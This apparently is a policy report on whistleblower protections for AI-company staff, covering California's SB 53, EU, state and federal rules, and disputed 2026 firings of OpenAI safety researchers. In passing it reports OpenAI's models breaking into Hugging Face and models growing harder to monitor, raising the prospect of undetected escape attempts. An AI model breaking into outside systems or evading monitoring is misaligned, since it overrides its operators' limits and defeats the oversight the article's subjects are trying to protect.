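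Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people with a pathogen. That risk could qualify, but the statute does not set a probability at which a risk becomes material. If the researcher were instead nearly certain that a chatbot would lead 200 vulnerable users to harm themselves over the next year, one at a time, that danger would fall outside the definition because it involves many separate incidents, none of a listed kind. A cyberattack that a human directs with a model's help also falls outside the definition, however large it is.

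The law also limits who may receive the report. Covered employees can go to the attorney general, including through a telephone hotline, or to a federal authority. Inside the company, they can go to a manager with authority over them or to another covered employee with the power to investigate. The statute does not define "federal authority", and both LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. The statute does not mention reports to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

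Developers must remind covered employees of these rights, either with a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing every year. Developers also may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report.

If a report through the anonymous internal channel accuses a director, the company need not share it with that director. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. The law also does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

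If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue it, the judge must consider whether retaliation would frighten other staff. The judge can also make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

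LawAI puts the maximum state fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a large developer's misleading risk report. A lawsuit could cost the company far more than the retaliation fine, but Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages, so employees may have to litigate over what they can recover. LawAI, however, expects the Labor Code's existing remedies to include damages.

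### Three people and one misleading report

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco states in a published risk report that its new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, even though an internal test showed that it does. The safety researcher who ran the test, an engineer on the product team and a contractor hired to attack the model have all seen the result.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. An employee who reports such a statement is therefore reporting a violation of the law.

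The researcher is almost certainly a covered employee. She can report the test result to the attorney general or a federal authority as evidence of a false statement, a catastrophic danger or both. She can also use the anonymous channel. Under section 1102.5, she can also report the false statement to other government bodies, such as the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports.

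The engineer is probably not a covered employee, but section 1102.5 still protects him if he reports the statement as a breach of the law. It covers him if he writes that the company has misled the public about its tests, but may not if he writes only that the model is too dangerous to sell. Luskin adds that Californian employees can also sue over dismissals that violate public policy, under court decisions rather than these statutes. The engineer may not have access to the anonymous channel, because SB 53 requires it only for covered employees.

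The contractor may know as much as the researcher, but neither statute protects contractors. If he reports the result, the company can end his contract and perhaps sue him for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. He could argue that years of full-time work for one company made him in effect an employee, but he would not know whether a court agreed until after he had reported.

All three can send the evidence to the AI Office from San Francisco, but EU law will not protect them there. SB 53 protects covered employees who report outside the company to the attorney general or federal authorities, but not those who report to a European regulator. Section 1102.5 refers to government agencies in general, and it is uncertain whether a California court would include a foreign one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests that American staff may sometimes qualify for protection under US securities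 law if the information shows that the company misled its shareholders.

If the three worked at the company's Dublin office under Irish contracts, the Directive would treat them alike. The AI Act does not require developers to publish risk reports, so they would have to connect the false report to a breach of a duty the Act does impose. They could argue that the company failed to reduce a systemic risk it had found, as Article 55 requires, or that it gave the AI Office false answers to a formal request.

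| | Reports the false statement in California | Reports only the danger in California | Reports a breach of the AI Act in Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protection under SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protection if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold | Protection under the Directive |
| Product engineer | Protection under section 1102.5 | Probably none under either statute | Protection under the Directive |
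| Contractor | None, unless a court treats him as an employee | None, unless a court treats him as an employee | Protection under the Directive |

### Does California protect too few people?

Early drafts of SB 53 covered all employees, contractors, board members and company officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, removed contractors, board members and officers, and limited which employees could report a danger. Three months earlier, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

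This omission is serious because developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The same late changes removed protection for outside evaluation organisations, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. A non-disclosure agreement could therefore stop an evaluator from telling a regulator, or even the developer's own board, that the company had ignored a dangerous result. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, car and rail workers and found that those laws already protect contractors.

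SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before any harm occurs. The newspaper's comparison is therefore wrong to list reports made before any harm as "not protected." The mistake seems to come from the statute's definition of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. That definition helps determine which employees are covered, but it does not limit what they may report.

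Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough. This overstates the legal burden, since the law requires only reasonable cause. But it may describe how an employee feels when the company's lawyers are likely to argue that the danger was too small because only 40 people would have died.

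The bill's defenders argue wider protection would have had drawbacks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies worried about their trade secrets and about being drawn into public disputes. In his view, protecting more people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly. LawAI acknowledges that limiting reports about catastrophic risk to safety staff may also make those reports better informed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, stressed that it protects warnings about practices that break no law. Such protection is new for AI staff in California, though other industries have had it for years.

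The trade-secret argument against protecting contractors is weak, because letting them report to the attorney general would add few ways for secrets to leak. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to the press, it exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and it requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets before sharing those reports with other parts of government. The concern about volume is more reasonable, since poor reports could overwhelm a small office, as they have overwhelmed some bug bounties. But lawmakers could hire more staff to sort the reports instead of leaving well-informed people unprotected.

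The state also has to know how to respond to a good report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, so the result is not a fair measure of opinion across the industry. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, but even an expert may be unable to do much about a danger that breaks no law. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases.

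SB 53 also covers only some companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known developers above the law's computing threshold, and only OpenAI as large enough to need the anonymous channel. That count may have changed, and it relied on what companies had disclosed about their training, so employees elsewhere might not know whether the law applies to their employer.

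### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to METR (2026), but staff there will rely on the state's existing whistleblower law. That law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers contractors, so a contractor who has no protection in San Francisco could have it in New York for the same report. The law has no threshold of 50 casualties, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough.

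Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to METR's comparison, will require yearly independent audits starting a year later. Illinois employees already have broader protection than most employees in California, because an amendment to the state's general whistleblower law, in effect since January 2025, covers good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. General laws like this one apply to AI companies without lawmakers having to define a catastrophic risk or a covered employee. California could probably have achieved more by amending section 1102.5 in the same way.

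A federal law would give staff in every state the same protection, but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass one. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the leading proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan proposal, also has whistleblower provisions.

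Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* sets out:

- a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a security failure that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology

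The last of these would help security staff who test a developer's defences. If a red team reached the decoy weights and managers refused to fix the weakness, a tester could report this without waiting for a theft. In California, the same tester would need to show that the company had broken its own published framework or created a catastrophic risk.

The bill would also stop companies from enforcing non-disclosure agreements against whistleblowers or forcing them into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this comes too late for an employee who is still deciding whether to speak. Even unenforceable agreements frighten employees, who often don't know that no court would uphold them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, can punish a company simply for imposing a silencing agreement, and one such case ended in an $18 million penalty.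 SB 53 also bans the agreement itself, but only for covered employees and without a penalty on that scale.

AI staff often receive much of their pay in company shares that they can sell only when the company arranges it, so an employer may be able to threaten someone with a loss of millions without dismissing them. The federal proposals do not expressly treat taking back those shares or blocking their sale as retaliation, and SB 53 does not mention this threat either. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the federal bill would settle whether it counts as retaliation, and there seems to be no good argument against adding it.

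The bill would not pay whistleblowers a reward, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Rewards under the Dodd-Frank Act come out of penalties, so a warning about a danger that breaks no law would usually produce no money for a reward.

### What companies promise their own staff

A developer can promise more than the law requires, for instance by protecting its contractors in California. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so in October 2024, after criticism of the agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. The policy forbids retaliation and gives staff an anonymous hotline.

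The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, contained narrower commitments, though one went further. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to a designated officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 does not protect public warnings, so this promise could matter more than the statute to an employee in San Francisco.

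A whistleblower policy can look generous but omit what employees most need to know. LawAI warns that staff may not trust a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of the report. A useful policy would name someone independent to receive reports, promise not to try to identify anonymous reporters, guarantee that nobody will lose shares for reporting, and state whether contractors can use the channel. The Code encourages companies to make their policies readily available to workers and suggests publishing them online, where applicants could compare them before accepting a job.

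Employees may struggle to enforce a promise that appears only in a staff handbook. A large developer in California could make its whistleblower promises more credible by putting them in its published safety framework. If it then broke them, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation instead of $10,000.

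## Do whistleblower protections hold in a real dispute?

Courts have barely tested the new protections for AI staff, so most of the evidence comes from disputes that became public. The best documented are at OpenAI, which has loosened its staff agreements under pressure but has also dismissed several safety employees in disputed circumstances.

### The 2024 agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Many OpenAI employees earned more in units, a kind of share in the company, than in salary. The papers they signed on joining gave them 60 days after leaving to sign a "general release". If they refused, OpenAI could cancel even the units they had already earned. People usually understand a general release as giving up the right to sue over past events, but OpenAI's also included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The forum post *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees*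 questioned whether staff had really agreed to a condition their original papers did not spell out.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance division in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and so risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Vox reported the terms that May. Press coverage, with little help from the law, then led OpenAI to say it would not cancel anyone's vested units and to release most former staff from the agreement.

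In June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and a promise not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the accompanying accusations were thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements stopped them from saying more. That is plausible, but outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were silenced by contract or had little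 to report.

Another dispute that year concerned Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired in the spring. He said the real reason was that he had raised security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this and accused him of leaking information in a document he shared with outside researchers. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his reply that the supposedly secret plan to solve alignment within four years was already public. He also said a lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

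The whistleblowing policy OpenAI published in October 2024 did not end such disputes. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. It said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal is retaliation.

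### Three dismissals in October 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which largely means keeping their written reasoning something people can follow. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

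On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. OpenAI fired the three researchers two days later, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they were initially accused of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. On 9 October the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told NPR that the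 three had broken policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Police had also recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but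 security-conscious people also use them routinely.

The researchers published their own account on 8 October, in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. The Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, and OpenAI was still writing its policies during it. They also deny giving The Information the material for a September article about model designs that are harder to monitor, and argue that the article damaged their own work. Constantin reports that they deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

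OpenAI has not published a separate reason for each dismissal. In the letter and in social media posts, the researchers have described what the company told them. NPR and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quote the posts.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
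| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | METR's access agreement; his messages to METR |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior staff supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | Emails with managers and directors; the material he shared |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes | IT requests; mailbox logs |

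Korbak and OpenAI contradict each other about METR's role in the firings. Korbak says the only reason he was given, orally, was his communication with METR. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. METR declined to comment to NPR.

The public does not know what information left the company, whether the rules at the time allowed it, or whether the researchers' views on safety influenced the decision. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect former employees' privacy, to protect itself in court, or because its case is weak. The researchers' account is also incomplete, since they have not published the messages at issue and did not respond to NPR's requests for interviews. Both sides could be partly right, because someone working in good faith under unclear rules can still send an outsider something that the company reasonably regards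 as secret.

Turner, Scorah and Koch, who write as advocates for AI whistleblowers, treat the dismissals as evidence that AI companies cannot police themselves. They emphasize that the company promised openness to evaluators and then fired an evaluator's main contact. The two-day gap between the promise and the firing is weak evidence of motive, however, because the company's investigation probably began before Brockman signed the accord.

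Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but individual members cannot compel a company to reply.

California has stronger powers. Its attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September as part of an inquiry that includes the Hugging Face break-in, and the California Department of Justice announced the subpoena the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the attorney general sued the company over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance'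 in new lawsuit* (2026). Neither the subpoena nor the lawsuit is known to concern the dismissals, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

### Would the law protect them?

Talking to a private evaluator is probably not a protected disclosure in California. SB 53 and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protect reports to certain public authorities and certain people inside the company. METR and Redwood Research are neither, even though OpenAI invited them in. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has a similar gap. Measure 3.5 of the Code protects the evaluators themselves but doesn't mention employees who help them.

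A legal claim would therefore have to rest on something else the researchers did. They could argue that OpenAI fired them for what they told their managers and used the confidentiality breaches as a pretext, as Balesni alleges. Korbak had worked on why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. A warning that OpenAI could no longer detect a model's attempt to escape its control might concern a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but a general argument for slower development probably would not. Outsiders cannot judge which of these the researchers' internal warnings resembled without seeing them.

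Section 1102.5 also forbids a company from retaliating against an employee it believes may give information to a government agency. This could matter because two of the three had investigated the incident California was examining. But nothing public suggests they planned to approach the state, or that OpenAI thought they did.

Employers in California can normally dismiss people without giving a reason, so an employee dismissed by OpenAI would first have to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to justify the dismissal by a stricter standard, clear and convincing evidence.

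If a judge thought there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would have fired Korbak over his messages alone, the company would win on that point under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" but lose under the clear and convincing standard. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees suing under section 1102.5 do not also have to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext.

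The most useful evidence would be the written policy in force on the day of each message. OpenAI would have a strong defence if it had told Korbak in writing which information METR could receive and he had sent more, but a much weaker one if it wrote the rule afterwards. A court would also want to know when the investigation of the three researchers began, who started it, and what those people knew about the researchers' safety concerns.

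How OpenAI treated other staff could matter just as much. Firing Wang for opening the wrong email would look suspicious if colleagues who did the same usually got a reminder, but dismissing a safety researcher for sending model designs outside would look like ordinary enforcement if the company routinely fired people for that. The disappearing messages could hurt both sides, because OpenAI may be unable to prove what a message contained and the researchers may be unable to prove it was harmless.

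A lawsuit could force the company to produce many of these records. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer has sued in a California state court, claiming the company fired him after he repeatedly raised safety and bias concerns about its chatbot, Grok. If that case reaches a judgment, it may reveal more about the law than the public argument at OpenAI has. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's subpoena could change that for Hugging Face, but the public will see the documents only if the state releases them or uses them in court.

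### What happens to whistleblowers in other industries

SB 53's burden of proof resembles the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has a longer record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of decisions under that Act. Federal investigators ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6%, and employees won 6.5% of their appeals to administrative judges. Some employees settled, so these rates understate how many got something. Many employees lost because officials decided that the law did not cover them or their report, before anyone examined the employer's motive. AI staff could face the same obstacle, since SB 53 narrowly defines who may report, what they may report and to whom.

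Estimates of how often companies retaliate depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, and 82% of those publicly named said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were serious frauds that threatened whole companies, so the figure probably overstates the risk of retaliation for an ordinary report.

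The US Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of about 42,000 federal employees included far more routine cases. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified said they had experienced threats or reprisals. Respondents also cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about whether it would punish them. An AI company that ignores warnings may therefore receive few of them, even if it protects whistleblowers.

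Many reports seem to lead to no action. In 2013 the British charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich analysed 1,000 cases from the charity's advice line. Callers said that nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing in 74% of the cases, and that their employer had dismissed them in 15%. People seldom call an advice line when a report has gone well, so both figures are probably too high for whistleblowers in general.

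Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) offers better evidence that internal channels can help. It uses more than a million reports from about a thousand American companies, and finds that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so the channel may not explain the whole difference. But the finding suggests that managers are wrong to treat a busy hotline as a sign of failure.

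There is much less evidence from AI companies. The survey that Ganz and Koch cite measured trust in the government, so it cannot show how many people at a developer know about its internal channel, or whether they have trusted it less since October. The Code suggests anonymous staff surveys, which would answer both questions if companies published the results, ideally with the number of people who declined to take part.

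At least one reported warning at OpenAI failed. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

### Catching thieves without catching whistleblowers

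The Code of Practice encourages developers to watch their staff for insider threats and to protect those who report systemic risks. These aims conflict because whistleblowers and thieves may both open files outside their usual work, contact outsiders and use encrypted messages.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom five are stealing secrets and 50 regularly talk to outside safety organisations. Its monitoring software flags 80% of the thieves, 30% of the people with safety contacts and 2% of everyone else. That is four thieves, 15 people with safety contacts and about 99 others. Software that looks for unusual outside contact would tend to produce this pattern. Among those flagged, an investigator with no record of authorised contacts would find nearly four people with safety contacts for every thief.

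Integrity tests can make this worse. If testers pose as evaluators or journalists to see who talks, staff may stop answering the real ones. Companies would do better to test whether employees resist bribes or requests for model weights, since a genuine safety report requires neither.

The American government faced the same conflict after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of secret documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes in 2011, and a year later forbade retaliation against intelligence staff who reported wrongdoing to approved recipients. Edward Snowden, who leaked surveillance documents to journalists in 2013, later argued that the protections did not cover contractors like him. The system depends on staff trusting the approved recipients and on the protections covering everyone with access to the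 secrets.

An AI developer could begin by publishing a list of approved recipients. It should include the authorities the law already names, an independent director and a named contact at each outside evaluator. Contacting anyone on the list would not in itself count as misconduct, even if monitoring software flagged it. The company could still limit what staff send. Model weights would always be off limits, but staff could usually explain a danger with test results and incident records. The company should also avoid logging visits to the AI Office's whistleblower tool or calls to the attorney general's hotline.

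Before work begins, the company needs a written agreement for evaluators that states which categories of information each may receive, through which channel, and who can approve an exception quickly. Such an agreement would have answered many of the questions about Korbak. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations. If evaluators also get the employee-like access that Altman endorsed, they can look up many records themselves, and staff will not have to decide what to pass on.

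Such agreements have drawbacks. People speak less freely in a channel their employer records, and a company can end its contract with an evaluator that asks awkward questions. Staff therefore still need a confidential way to report concerns to an authority that the company did not choose.

Before a company dismisses an employee who has raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator in the past year, someone outside the management chain should also review the evidence and give written reasons. The company could suspend the employee's access immediately, so the review would not give a thief more time to take information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could do the review, although directors also have a duty to the company. An outside reviewer would be more independent but would need to see some of the secrets at issue.

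Aviation has gone further by sending reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, controllers and others on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has received more than two million reports.

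A similar body for AI could take reports from people at several developers. This would help protect whistleblowers' anonymity, because a report about a failed test is easier to trace when everyone knows which company it came from and only four people there ran the test. It would be less useful for accusations that executives deliberately hid a danger, because an investigator cannot pursue those without names and documents.

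### Leaving in public

Some people skip these channels and resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). NPR reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision and that his resignation caught lawmakers' attention. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

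A public resignation has some advantages over a formal report. Nobody has to decide whether the danger meets a legal threshold, and the company cannot bury the warning in an internal investigation. Two days after NPR reported Coxon's warnings, Altman endorsed wider access for evaluators. Several other incidents and critics were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so Coxon's warnings were not the only cause. Still, the response came faster than the one the two employees reportedly received when they warned OpenAI's executives privately.

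People who resign, however, are still bound by confidentiality agreements and may have shares to lose. They can usually describe their fears in general terms but cannot publish the test result that caused them. The 2024 letter had the same weakness. Each resignation also leaves the company with one fewer person who might object to the next release.

Staff can reduce the personal risk by speaking publicly as a group while they are still employed. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Korbak et al. count 394 people at OpenAI among the signatories. A company can hardly fire that many staff at once, but a letter that hundreds of people are willing to sign will rarely contain the specific, secret evidence a regulator needs.
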